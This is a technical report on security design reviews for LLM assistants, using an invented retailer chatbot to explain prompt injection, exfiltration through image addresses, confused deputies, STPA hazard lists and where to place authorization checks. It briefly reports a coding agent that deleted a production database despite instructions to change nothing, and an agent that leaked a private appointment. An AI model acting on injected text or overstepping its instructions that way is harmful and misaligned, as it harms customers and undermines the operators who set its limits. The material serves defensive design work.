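# Enforcement points and control types in the security design of LLM assistants

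## The parts of an LLM assistant and what a design review decides

An LLM assistant is an application that converses with people in ordinary language. It passes text to a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text one small piece at a time, and then displays or acts on the output. Many assistants also look up records, send messages and move money. A security design review examines the plan of such an application before release. It decides which outcomes must never happen, where in the system each can be stopped, and how far the retailer, bank or hospital that runs the assistant can trust the mechanism that stops it. Early review matters because, as Anderson (1972) warned the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit.

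A prohibited outcome is a state of the world or a disclosure that the assistant must not bring about, whatever the cause. An enforcement point is a place in the system where code or a person can inspect a request, action or data flow and stop it before it takes effect. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a prohibited outcome.

### A retailer's support assistant

This report uses an invented example throughout. An online retailer puts a chat window on its website, where customers, signed in or not, ask about deliveries, returns and their accounts. The assistant behind the window has a model, which the retailer rents from a supplier, and five tools.

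| Tool | What it does | What the model fills in | Service behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | Returns passages from the public help pages | Search words | Help-page index |
| Read an order | Returns items, price, address, status and delivery note | Order number | Order database |
| Change email address | Replaces the address on an account | New address | Account service |
| Issue a refund | Sends money back to the card that paid | Order number, amount | Payment service |
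| Email a transcript | Sends a copy of the conversation | Recipient's address | Mail service |

The tools differ in how much harm they can do. A search returns only what the website already publishes. A change of email address can give someone else control of an account, because password resets go to that address. The transcript tool can also do harm, because it sends text outside the retailer's systems to an address given in the chat. The delivery note also matters because it is free text that a customer, a courier or a gift sender may have written.

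### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a customer writes that her parcel arrived broken and asks for her money back on order 4417.

Her browser already holds a session token, a long random string that the retailer's web server issued when she opened the site. If she has logged in, the server's session record links that token to her account. If she has not, she is an unauthenticated user, meaning the system has not verified her identity. Typing a name and an order number into the chat does not change the session record or verify her identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting that party access to something.

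Next, application code assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this turn. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions on tone, returns policy and tool use. The code then appends descriptions of the five tools, the earlier turns of the conversation, any memory (notes stored from previous conversations), any retrieved help pages, and finally the customer's message.

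The model then produces more text, which may include an answer for the customer, a tool call (a structured request to run a function), or both. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* explains that a tool call is typically a JSON object, a short piece of text with labelled fields, containing the function's name and arguments. The model does not access the database or move money itself. Application code reads the call, runs the function, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. For the broken parcel, the model might run three times, first to request order 4417, then to request the refund, and finally to reply to the customer. By the second run, the context contains the delivery note, which the retailer did not write and the customer may not have written either.

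The services behind the tools receive ordinary network requests, each with a credential attached. The choice of credential is one of the most consequential in the design. If the application uses its own all-purpose credential, it can fetch any customer's order, and only the order number in the model's output determines which one it fetches. NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends instead that the surrounding code pass along the active user's session token, so that the order service applies the same checks as it would to a request the user made through the website. It also recommends that the backend look up the user's ID and that the model never supply it.

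The last step is display, in which the browser turns the answer into formatted text, links and images. This step can do damage on its own, and a review that stops at the last tool call will miss it. In a July 2025 post on its defences against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft describes how an answer can include an image whose web address points to an attacker's server and contains the user's data. When the browser requests the image to show it, it sends the data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

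### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. It is direct when the user types it, for example by claiming that the refund limit no longer applies. It is indirect when it appears in material the model reads, such as a delivery note worded as an order to the assistant, and the user is then usually the victim. Microsoft lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool call results as places where indirect injections can appear. It adds that a plain text file is enough and that the wording may be invisible to people.

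*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that treating prompt injection like SQL injection, as security engineers tend to do, is dangerous because the same fix does not work. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping commands separate from the values to be stored or compared, so the database cannot interpret what a visitor types as a command. An LLM does not separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and the retailer's system prompt reaches it in the same form as the delivery note.

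Researchers have tried to detect injected text, train models to rank real instructions above text that only looks like instructions, and mark untrusted passages. David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that lacks it. He expects them to reduce the problem but thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove it. Microsoft, which sells some of these defences, also calls the risk inherent. Baracaldo (2026) of IBM Research similarly concludes in *From Alignment to Access Control* that fine-tuning and related methods can narrow the model's security gap, but that no current method is guaranteed to close it.

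The argument from next-token prediction shows that a model is not guaranteed to resist attacks, but it does not prove that models fail often. A well-trained model might resist nearly every attempt. That is still weak protection for a public chat window, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and a thousand attempts, this is about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula suggests.

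It is therefore sensible to assume that some injections will succeed. Microsoft says that it designs its systems so that a successful injection need not harm customers, and likens this to the protections that keep a memory bug in ordinary software from becoming an exploit. David C says that, in the worst case, an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM. For the retailer, this means asking what would still limit an attacker who could call the refund and email-change functions directly.

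A prohibited outcome can occur without an attacker. Baracaldo recounts a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to change nothing, and cites research in which a missing file led an agent to take dangerous actions. The definition of a prohibited outcome therefore ends with "whatever the cause". A refund to the wrong person costs the same whether an attacker or a misread order number caused it.

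### What the review borrows from older systems

Computer security has dealt with untrustworthy programs for half a century, and a good deal of that work applies here almost unchanged.

Anderson's study for the Air Force concerned shared computers whose users held different security clearances. The danger was that an authorized user would write a program to access files beyond his clearance. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete.

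The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system's supervisor ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

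An LLM does worse as a gatekeeper. Anyone who can get text into its context can alter its behaviour, and nobody can inspect its billions of weights and show that it will decide every case correctly. Even a careful system prompt can't stop other code from calling a refund function directly. Anderson's requirements point to a small piece of ordinary code, outside the model, through which every tool call must pass. The concept also presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, a condition that a public chat window doesn't meet if it accepts anonymous messages.

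Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into a design principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, so that no path to a protected action bypasses the check. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Both points matter in a chat that may stay open for an hour, because a customer who could read order 4417 at the start may since have logged out.

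The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The help-page search needs no customer data. The order tool needs to read one customer's orders but doesn't need to write to any. LLMs are new in that the right set of privileges can shrink in the middle of a conversation. David C reports a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. NCC Group similarly states that a model that takes in several sources deserves only as much trust as the least trusted of them.

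If the rule is applied strictly, the assistant loses the refund tool once it has read order 4417 and its delivery note, just when the customer needs it. The retailer could withhold the note from the model, or allow the refund only after the customer presses a confirmation button that the model cannot press, but someone has to make that choice deliberately.

The confused deputy, an idea that came from a timesharing company in the 1970s, best describes the assistant's problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy's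 diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for his own file and could not direct it to the billing file by name alone.

The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler, acting for the customer with powers that the retailer has given it. Giving the order tool a reference to the signed-in customer's account, instead of an account number that the model types, closely follows Hardy's remedy. David C cautions that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is an "inherently confusable deputy", so better engineering around it limits the harm its confusion can cause without eliminating the confusion.

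### Enforcement points, decision points and the facts they need

The last borrowed idea is a division of labour. Its standard vocabulary comes from XACML, a language for writing access rules; the standards body OASIS (2013) published version 3.0. In a refund call, the policy enforcement point is the code that receives the call and can refuse to run it. Before running anything, it sends a request to the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a decision to allow or deny. That decision depends on which account the session belongs to, who placed order 4417, what the customer paid and how much the retailer has already refunded. The policy information point, which OASIS defines as a source of attribute values, supplies these facts. The retailer's staff write the rules at the policy administration point, which supplies them to the decision point. Baracaldo describes the same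 architecture but uses "policy information point" for the store of policies.

An XACML decision can also be "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable". An enforcement point that fails closed denies the action when a check errors, times out or lacks information, so it runs the refund only when the decision is "Permit".

The split makes policies easier to maintain. OASIS observes that when an enterprise configures each enforcement point separately, changing a policy becomes expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get a single view of the safeguards in effect. If the retailer's refund limit is set in the system prompt, the refund function and the payment service, the three will eventually differ. In a system with an LLM, the attribute source needs particular scrutiny, because a decision point can apply a correct rule and still approve a fraudulent refund if it relies on the model's own output to establish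 that the order belongs to the customer.

### The table that the review produces

The review produces a table with one row for each prohibited outcome. Each row gives the enforcement point, the control, its type (deterministic, probabilistic, model-based or human), a test, and an owner (the named person responsible for the row). Two rows for the retailer might look like this.

| Prohibited outcome | Enforcement point | Control | Type | Test | Owner |
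|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund on another customer's order | Refund function, before it contacts the payment service | Code compares the order's account with the session's account and denies on a mismatch or an error | Deterministic | Call the function with other customers' order numbers; every call must fail | Head of payments |
| An answer that promises a refund the returns policy rules out | Display, before the answer reaches the browser | A second model compares the answer with the returns page | Model-based | Put a fixed set of returns questions; wrong promises must stay under an agreed rate | Head of customer support |

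The refund row can contain "every call must fail" because the comparison uses facts that the model cannot write. The row about promises can only give a rate, because one model is checking another and some wrong promises will reach customers. Residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain once the controls are in place, and the head of customer support has to accept it by name or ask for a different design. A row with no enforcement point is itself a finding. If the retailer cannot identify where anything would stop a stranger from changing the email address on someone else's account, the tool that changes email addresses should not ship.

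## Listing the prohibited outcomes

The first column of the review's table matters most, because the retailer won't choose a control or write a test for an outcome that nobody listed. A team can fill that column by thinking about attackers or about harm, and the two approaches produce different lists.

### Outcomes first, then attacks

The retailer can write down a prohibited outcome once, whereas a list of attacks may keep growing. Microsoft describes four ways for injected text to get a user's data out of an assistant: an image's web address carries the data, the user clicks a link, a tool writes the data somewhere public, or the attacker learns the data one bit at a time by watching whether the assistant calls a tool. Somebody will probably find a fifth, but the retailer can already prohibit the outcome they all share, which is that a customer's data reaches a person with no right to it.

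An attack list also leaves out harm that nobody intended. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project and the agent picks the wrong Mike.

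The retailer can also use the list of prohibited outcomes to sort the reports it receives after launch. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. A customer who gets the support assistant to answer in rhyme has overridden its instructions but has not caused any outcome on the list.

An outcome list alone, though, doesn't show the retailer how each outcome might come about. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, report a wargame in which defenders and attackers analysed a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises through an AI agent. Both teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards. The researchers say this makes sense because hazards don't depend on how a system is built. The attackers then devised 21 attacks, of which the defenders had failed to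 anticipate 11. Ten of the 21 succeeded at least in part. In one successful attack, ambiguous signs of activity drew a drone away from the real threat, and the defenders had no countermeasure prepared. The attackers also identified a hazard that the defenders had missed, a drone that nobody can control.

The percentages mean little for a shop's chat window, because they come from a single exercise about drones and at least one attack needed practical testing to show whether it worked. But the exercise does suggest listing the outcomes first, because they are few and stable, and then looking for attacks that would cause each one. The team adds a row whenever an attack leads to harm that isn't on the list.

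### Deriving the list with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for deriving a list of prohibited outcomes. It is based on engineer Nancy Leveson's account of accidents, which treats safety as a matter of controlling how a whole system behaves, whereas older methods look for parts that fail. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues for the change because most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Builders of machine-learning products seldom use any method to look for hazards in advance, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025).

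John Thomas's chapter in the *STPA Handbook* starts with losses. A loss "involves something of value to stakeholders", so the analyst lists the stakeholders, writes down what each one values, and restates each value as a loss. The retailer's customers value their money, their privacy, control of their accounts and reliable information from the shop. The retailer values its money and its reputation. Gift senders and couriers are also stakeholders, because their names and remarks may appear in a delivery note.

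The next step is to list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are at their worst. The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers control only the system. The operators of a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material leaves the plant, but not where the wind carries it. Likewise, the retailer can control whether a stranger gets a customer's home address, but not what the stranger does with it. Each hazard is written with the system, the condition and the losses it may cause. For example, if "an account in the retailer's system carries an email address that its holder did not choose", the customer may lose money, privacy and the account itself.

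The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram showing which parts of the system send commands to which others and what information comes back. In the support assistant, commands run from the model through the application code to the services. Thomas distinguishes control from obedience because a component may be right to disregard a command, as the refund function is when the model requests a refund on someone else's order.

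With the commands laid out, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it. The assistant tells a customer that her refund is on its way but never calls the refund tool.
- The controller gives it when it should not. The assistant refunds an order that belongs to another account.
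- The command comes too early, too late or out of order. The payment service is slow to answer, so the assistant calls the refund tool again and the customer gets two refunds.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The assistant opens a customer's order history and keeps it open after she logs out. Only commands with a duration can fail in this way, so a refund cannot.

Every entry has to state the context in which the command is unsafe, because designers would have left out a command that was always unsafe. An entry belongs on the list even if a safeguard already exists. The retailer's accountants may check refunds every Friday, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the analysis has to include the case where they miss an improper refund.

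Analysts derive constraints by inverting the hazards. If the hazard is an email address that the account holder did not choose, the constraint is that every account must have an address its holder chose. A constraint can also specify what must happen after a failure. In an example from the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting of people who use these methods, one constraint requires a service to deliver data only to authorized entities, and another requires notifying the incident response and legal teams if it delivers data to anyone else. Neither constraint names a product or technique, which is consistent with Thomas's warning that choosing a solution early may hide better ones.

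In the last step, the analyst works out why an unsafe command might occur and connects the list of attacks to the list of outcomes. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks involve the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. For example, preventing a double refund requires the same rule whether the cause is a timeout or a customer's trick.

### What the method has produced for LLM systems

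For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues identified two losses to prevent. The user wants privacy, so one is the loss of private information. The other attendees want prompt news, so the second is the loss of timely updates. From these they derived two requirements, that notification emails contain only essential details and that the agent promptly tell attendees about changes. Neither is precise enough for code to check, so they rewrote them as specifications. Every event detail is off-limits to people who are not attending that event, and no email may contain data that is off-limits to its recipient. After each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

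The first specification removes a judgement that a model could get wrong. A model might fail to classify an appointment's title as sensitive, but the attendee list shows whether a colleague is on it. However, the rule also withholds harmless details unless the user confirms their release.

The researchers then described the agent in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used its analyser to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. This result is about a model of an agent, and the researchers had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls.

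Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a talk by Yury Niño, covers a bank's conversational agent, which is closer to the retailer's case. The hazards it lists are a privacy breach, a financial loss and a loss of service. One unsafe control action is the agent issuing a payment command without the user's confirmation. In the proposed test, a user says she will buy a $2,000 laptop if she saves $500 this month, and the agent fails if it buys the laptop. A list of attacks would be unlikely to include this test, because the user is speaking sincerely.

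*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM tool that helps with safety analysis. The control structure includes the model, the validators, the gate through which reports leave and the engineer on call. The hazards included an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered description that steered the analysis. The first two concern the software around the model, which a review that only tried to trick the model would not have covered.

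### Writing an outcome so that people can check it

A usable entry specifies who does what, to which object, and under which condition. Many first drafts contain vaguer entries, such as "the bot must not leak data". Two engineers can agree with that sentence and still disagree about whether the assistant may tell a caller that order 4417 has shipped.

| Vague entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| The bot must not leak data | The assistant shows an order's contents or delivery address to a person who is not signed in to the account that placed the order |
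| No unsafe account changes | The assistant changes the email address on an account to one that the account holder has not confirmed |
| Prevent refund abuse | The assistant refunds more on an order, counting all refunds together, than the customer paid for it |

The subject of each entry is always the assistant as a whole. If the subject were "the model", a bug in the refund function could pay out twice without breaching the entry. The handbook also advises against words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental", because they assume the definition the entry is supposed to supply. The first vague entry will need more sentences, because data can also leave in an emailed transcript or through the browser.

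### Recorded facts and matters of interpretation

The payment service's records show whether a refund exceeds the amount paid, but there is no such record of whether an answer misled someone, even though a misleading answer can have legal effect.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned such an answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy does not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

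Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the claim "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and resulting damage. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

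The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The retailer therefore can't rely on a link to its returns page to make up for wrong answers about returns. The ruling involved a small sum, and as a small-claims decision in one province, it won't decide cases elsewhere. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used an LLM, but the outcome belongs on the list either way.

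Some entries mix facts with interpretation. "The assistant grants a refund to which the customer is not entitled" covers both paying refunds and what the assistant says about them, so the reviewer should split it into two entries. The first, "The assistant issues a refund on an order whose return period has ended", depends only on the delivery date and today's date, so the retailer can enforce it with fixed code. The second, "The assistant tells a customer something about returns that contradicts the returns page", depends on what a sentence means, so the retailer needs a model or a person to judge it.

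The retailer can also narrow the second entry by having code determine whether the return period has ended and display the answer in a fixed sentence, so that the model doesn't have to answer that question.

### Ranking the entries

Severity is how bad one occurrence would be. In STPA, the analyst ranks the losses, and each hazard and unsafe command takes the rank of the loss it traces back to. Reversibility needs separate attention. Díaz and colleagues note that the damage from disclosure is often irreversible, and they single out large deletions, significant payments and changes to security settings as actions that need a person's confirmation. An email address that receives password resets is effectively a security setting. Reach is the number of people whom one cause can affect. A mistaken refund affects one order, but if the assistant has the returns policy wrong, it may misinform everyone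 who asks about it.

The retailer can estimate the likelihood of each outcome later, since it depends on controls that nobody has chosen yet. The retailer's ranking also doesn't predict which outcomes attackers will pursue. In the drone exercise, the defenders ranked loss of life first and sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked sensitive information first.

### Checking for gaps

Díaz and colleagues name two main risks of agents: rogue actions, meaning unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, and sensitive data disclosure. The reviewer can check the five tools and the display step for both. The transcript tool poses both risks because it can send a customer's data to a stranger and can also send a stranger's words in the retailer's name. Microsoft lists the second danger as phishing links from trusted sources, and observes that such messages pass the usual checks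 for forged senders because they come from the user's actual account. An email from the retailer's own mail service would also pass those checks.

Microsoft's list also includes running an attacker's commands on the system. The retailer can exclude this outcome because none of its tools runs code, but it should record the exclusion and the reason so that whoever adds a sixth tool knows to reconsider it.

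Air Canada's mistake does not fit well under either of Google's headings, unless "policy-violating" includes a wrong statement about policy. It fits more clearly among the hazard scenarios in Charnetzki (2025), which applies STPA to LLM systems that answer from retrieved documents. Those scenarios include unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt, and poor output that nobody detects or that the user cannot correct.

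### Two common mistakes, and the retailer's list

A common mistake is to list a mechanism instead of an outcome. In Google's banking example, the privacy hazard is a user sending prompts that bypass the filters and trick the agent into revealing internal information. That description doesn't cover an agent that reveals the same information to an honest customer. "The agent reveals the bank's internal information to a customer" covers both cases. "Prompt injection" is a poor entry for the same reason. The handbook makes the same point about "brake failure", which it treats as a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard.

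A list of prohibited outcomes can also mistakenly forbid what the product must do. An aircraft in flight is in a state that could lead to a loss, as Thomas remarks, but nobody would build an aircraft to keep it from flying. Prohibiting "The assistant reveals a customer's address" would stop the assistant from telling a customer where her own parcel is going, so the entry needs a condition at the end that separates the forbidden case from the ordinary one. A blanket ban can also cause a different loss. A calendar agent that sent no email would never leak an appointment, but attendees would not hear about room changes and would go to the wrong room.

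The handbook suggests combining system-level hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because a long list makes it harder to see what is missing. The retailer's list has eight entries, in order of priority.

| | Prohibited outcome | Decided from | Severity | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach of one cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant changes the email address on an account to one that the account holder has not confirmed | Recorded facts | High | Only in part, once someone has used the account | One account per call |
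| 2 | The assistant makes a customer's browser send conversation or account data to a server that the retailer has not approved | Recorded facts | High | No | Every chat that contains the same injected text |
| 3 | The assistant shows an order's contents or delivery address to a person who is not signed in to the account that placed the order | Recorded facts | High | No | One order per call |
| 4 | The assistant emails a transcript to an address that the person in the chat has not proved to be theirs | Recorded facts | High | No | One conversation per call |
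| 5 | The assistant tells a customer something about returns that contradicts the returns page | Interpretation | Medium | Usually, by honouring the answer | Everyone who asks the same question |
| 6 | The assistant refunds more on an order, counting all refunds together, than the customer paid for it | Recorded facts | Medium | Sometimes | One order |
| 7 | The assistant refunds an order for a person who is not signed in to the account that placed it | Recorded facts | Medium | Sometimes | One order per call |
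| 8 | The assistant tells a customer that a refund or an address change has gone through when the service has no record of it | Both: the service's record, and the meaning of the answer | Low | Yes | One customer |

Entry 7 ranks low because refunds go back to the card that paid, so a stranger who triggers one costs the retailer money but can't collect it. If the retailer later lets customers choose where a refund goes, entry 7 should rank with the first four.

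## Finding the enforcement points for each outcome

Each of the eight outcomes needs a place where something can stop it. A request to the support assistant can pass through ten such places, which differ mainly in which facts are available. The code that accepts a chat message has the customer's session but not the order, while the order service has the order but can identify the requester only if the application passes that information on. If a team puts every check in the chat application because that is the part it is building, some of those checks will lack the facts they need.

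### Before the model acts

Session entry is the point where the web server accepts a message. Code there has the session token and the text, so it can reject an expired session, limit how many messages one visitor sends, and decide which tools the conversation gets based on how thoroughly the retailer has verified the visitor's identity. But it runs before the model acts. It can't determine whether "can you check 4417?" concerns the customer's own order, and it never receives the delivery note, which comes later from the order database.

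Retrieval selects the help pages and records that go into the context, and it is the last chance to keep a document from the model altogether. The retailer's index contains only public pages, so there is little to filter today, but if someone adds the staff guide to refund exceptions, the retrieval code will have to keep it out of customers' chats. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers from a company's own files, has the same problem on a larger scale. Microsoft says in its July 2025 post that customers can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. A permission check doesn't make the text safe, though, because a page that every customer may read can still contain an injection.

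During context assembly, code still has each piece of text separately, with a record of its source. The model then receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, so context assembly is the right place to drop the delivery note or mark it as untrusted. Microsoft's marking technique, Spotlighting, puts random delimiters around the untrusted text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, for example in base64. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Marking relies on the model following that instruction, while dropping the note works however the model behaves. Because tool results arrive between runs of the model, this code has to run before every run, not only when the customer's message comes in.

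The model can decline to request a refund and, unlike ordinary code, can consider what the customer means. But an attacker's text can directly influence the model, so AWS, in *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, calls authorization through prompt instructions alone insufficient and asks for an external check before the tool runs. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft reports an internal test with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts, in which relying on written safety instructions led to a policy violation rate of 26.67 per cent. Microsoft was introducing software that adds external checks, and the rate would differ with another model or set of prompts, but even a tenth of it would be too high for refunds.

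### Between the model and the records

Tool dispatch is the application code that reads the model's tool call and runs the function. It has access to the tool's name, the arguments, the session and the full conversation so far. It can block the call, hold it until the customer confirms, or overwrite one of the model's arguments with a value from the session. It can't check requests that reach a service by another route.

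A tool gateway is a separate server between one or more assistants and their tools. If the retailer later builds an assistant for its phone line, both assistants can share the gateway and its rules. The gateway that AWS describes denies requests by default and evaluates each one before the tool runs, using facts such as the user's role, the tool's arguments and the time of day. A gateway typically handles one request at a time without the surrounding conversation, and it doesn't store the requested order.

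The service behind the tool has the order record, including who placed order 4417, what she paid and how much the retailer has already refunded. It also receives requests from every other program that uses it, such as the retailer's website. It does not have the conversation, and a request for a customer's own order is identical whether she asked for it or an injected instruction caused it. The service also has no control over the data after it has answered.

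### What the assistant stores and what leaves it

A memory write saves a note for later conversations, so a check there has to prevent harm that may occur weeks later. The check has access to the proposed note and the session that produced it. It can reject a note based on delivery notes or other outside text, and it can tie each saved note to one account. If the retailer tied notes to the browser instead, the assistant could show the last customer's address to the next person using a library computer. The check will miss a note that looks harmless but misleads the model later.

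Network egress is where traffic leaves the retailer's own servers, and a firewall there can block a destination regardless of what caused the request. OpenAI uses this kind of limit in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it announced in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, web browsing uses stored copies of pages and sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks*, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting targets the last stage of a leak, when data would leave, and injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer. Willison (2026) points out that these limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined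 attempt to extract data.

Egress rules miss data sent to an approved destination. The retailer has to let its mail service send mail, so a firewall won't stop a transcript from being emailed to the wrong person. The firewall also doesn't cover the customer's browser, which runs on her own network.

The display step therefore has to block images whose web addresses carry data to an attacker's server. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a vulnerability of this kind, Microsoft blocked the leak itself with a deterministic measure, so the protection didn't depend on recognising the injected text. It also looked for variants and blocked certain untrusted links. The retailer can apply the same idea by having the display code delete any image that doesn't come from the retailer's own image server before the answer reaches the browser. This rule depends only on the image's address,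 so text in a delivery note can't override it.

Many assistants show an answer word by word as the model produces it. If this one does, the display code must hold back each link or image until it has checked the whole address. Otherwise, the browser may request the image before the check is complete. Display code also can't reverse a refund that has already been issued. A rule about image addresses won't catch another customer's street name in plain text.

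### Working backwards from the outcome

Following a request forwards shows where a check is possible. To find where one is needed, the reviewer starts from the outcome and works backwards:

1. Find the last irreversible step, after which the retailer can't fully repair the harm.
2. List every path by which the system could reach that step, including paths that don't involve the model.
3. Put the check at a point before that step where all the paths meet.

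The last irreversible step may come later than the outcome. When the assistant changes the email address on an account, the retailer can still change it back, but the damage becomes hard to repair once someone uses the new address to reset the password. The main check belongs before the change, but the retailer has a second chance to prevent the damage if it refuses password resets for a day after any change of address and notifies the old address during that time.

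The list of credentials that the order service accepts is a better starting point for finding the paths than an architecture diagram, which shows only the paths that somebody intended. Each credential belongs to at least one program, and each program is a path, even if nobody remembers building it. The reviewer then has to look for copies of the data outside the service, since the service's credentials don't protect those. If the paths don't all pass through a common point, the retailer can close some of them or check each one separately.

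### Tracing one customer's order to another customer's screen

Entry 3 on the retailer's list is the assistant showing an order to someone who is not signed in to the account that placed it. The last irreversible step is the text appearing on that person's screen. A reviewer working back from that step might find six paths to it.

| Path to another customer's order | Check on tool calls in the chat application | Check at a tool gateway | Check in the order service |
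|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests someone else's order number | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A "track my parcel" button in the chat window fetches an order without the model | Misses it | Misses it, unless the button also uses the gateway | Stops it |
| The retailer adds a phone assistant next year | Misses it | Stops it, if the phone assistant uses the gateway | Stops it |
| A developer's forgotten test page calls the order service directly | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it, if the service insists on a customer's session |
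| The order tool returns a stored copy from an earlier request | Stops it, if the check runs before the tool looks for a copy | Misses it, if the copy is in the chat application | Misses it |
| A memory note contains details from another customer's conversation | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A check on the chat application's tool calls covers only the requests the model makes there. Requests from the tracking button, the phone assistant and the test page bypass that check, but they still have to go through the order service, because the orders are stored there.

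The order service also records who placed each order. The chat application has an order number from the model and an account from the session, but it would have to query the order service to find out who placed the order, and so would a gateway. The order service can compare the customer's account with the one on the order itself if the application passes on the customer's session token, as NCC Group recommends. AWS lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI says that access in ChatGPT doesn't override permissions in the connected source system.

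The last two rows involve copies that have already left the order service. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of reusing an earlier check, and their concern applies to the stored order because the order service approved the original request for a different customer. The retailer can file each copy under both the account and the order number, or stop keeping copies. The memory note needs the separate rule that attaches notes to one account. Even with these controls, a customer may read her own order with proper authorization and the transcript may then be sent to a stranger, so entry 4 is a separate outcome.

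### Comparing the three placements

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a check that runs inside the agent's process. Their library modifies the software an application uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent, sends the call to a separate decision service and waits for a decision to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. Existing agent code needs almost no changes, and the median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which a customer wouldn't notice.

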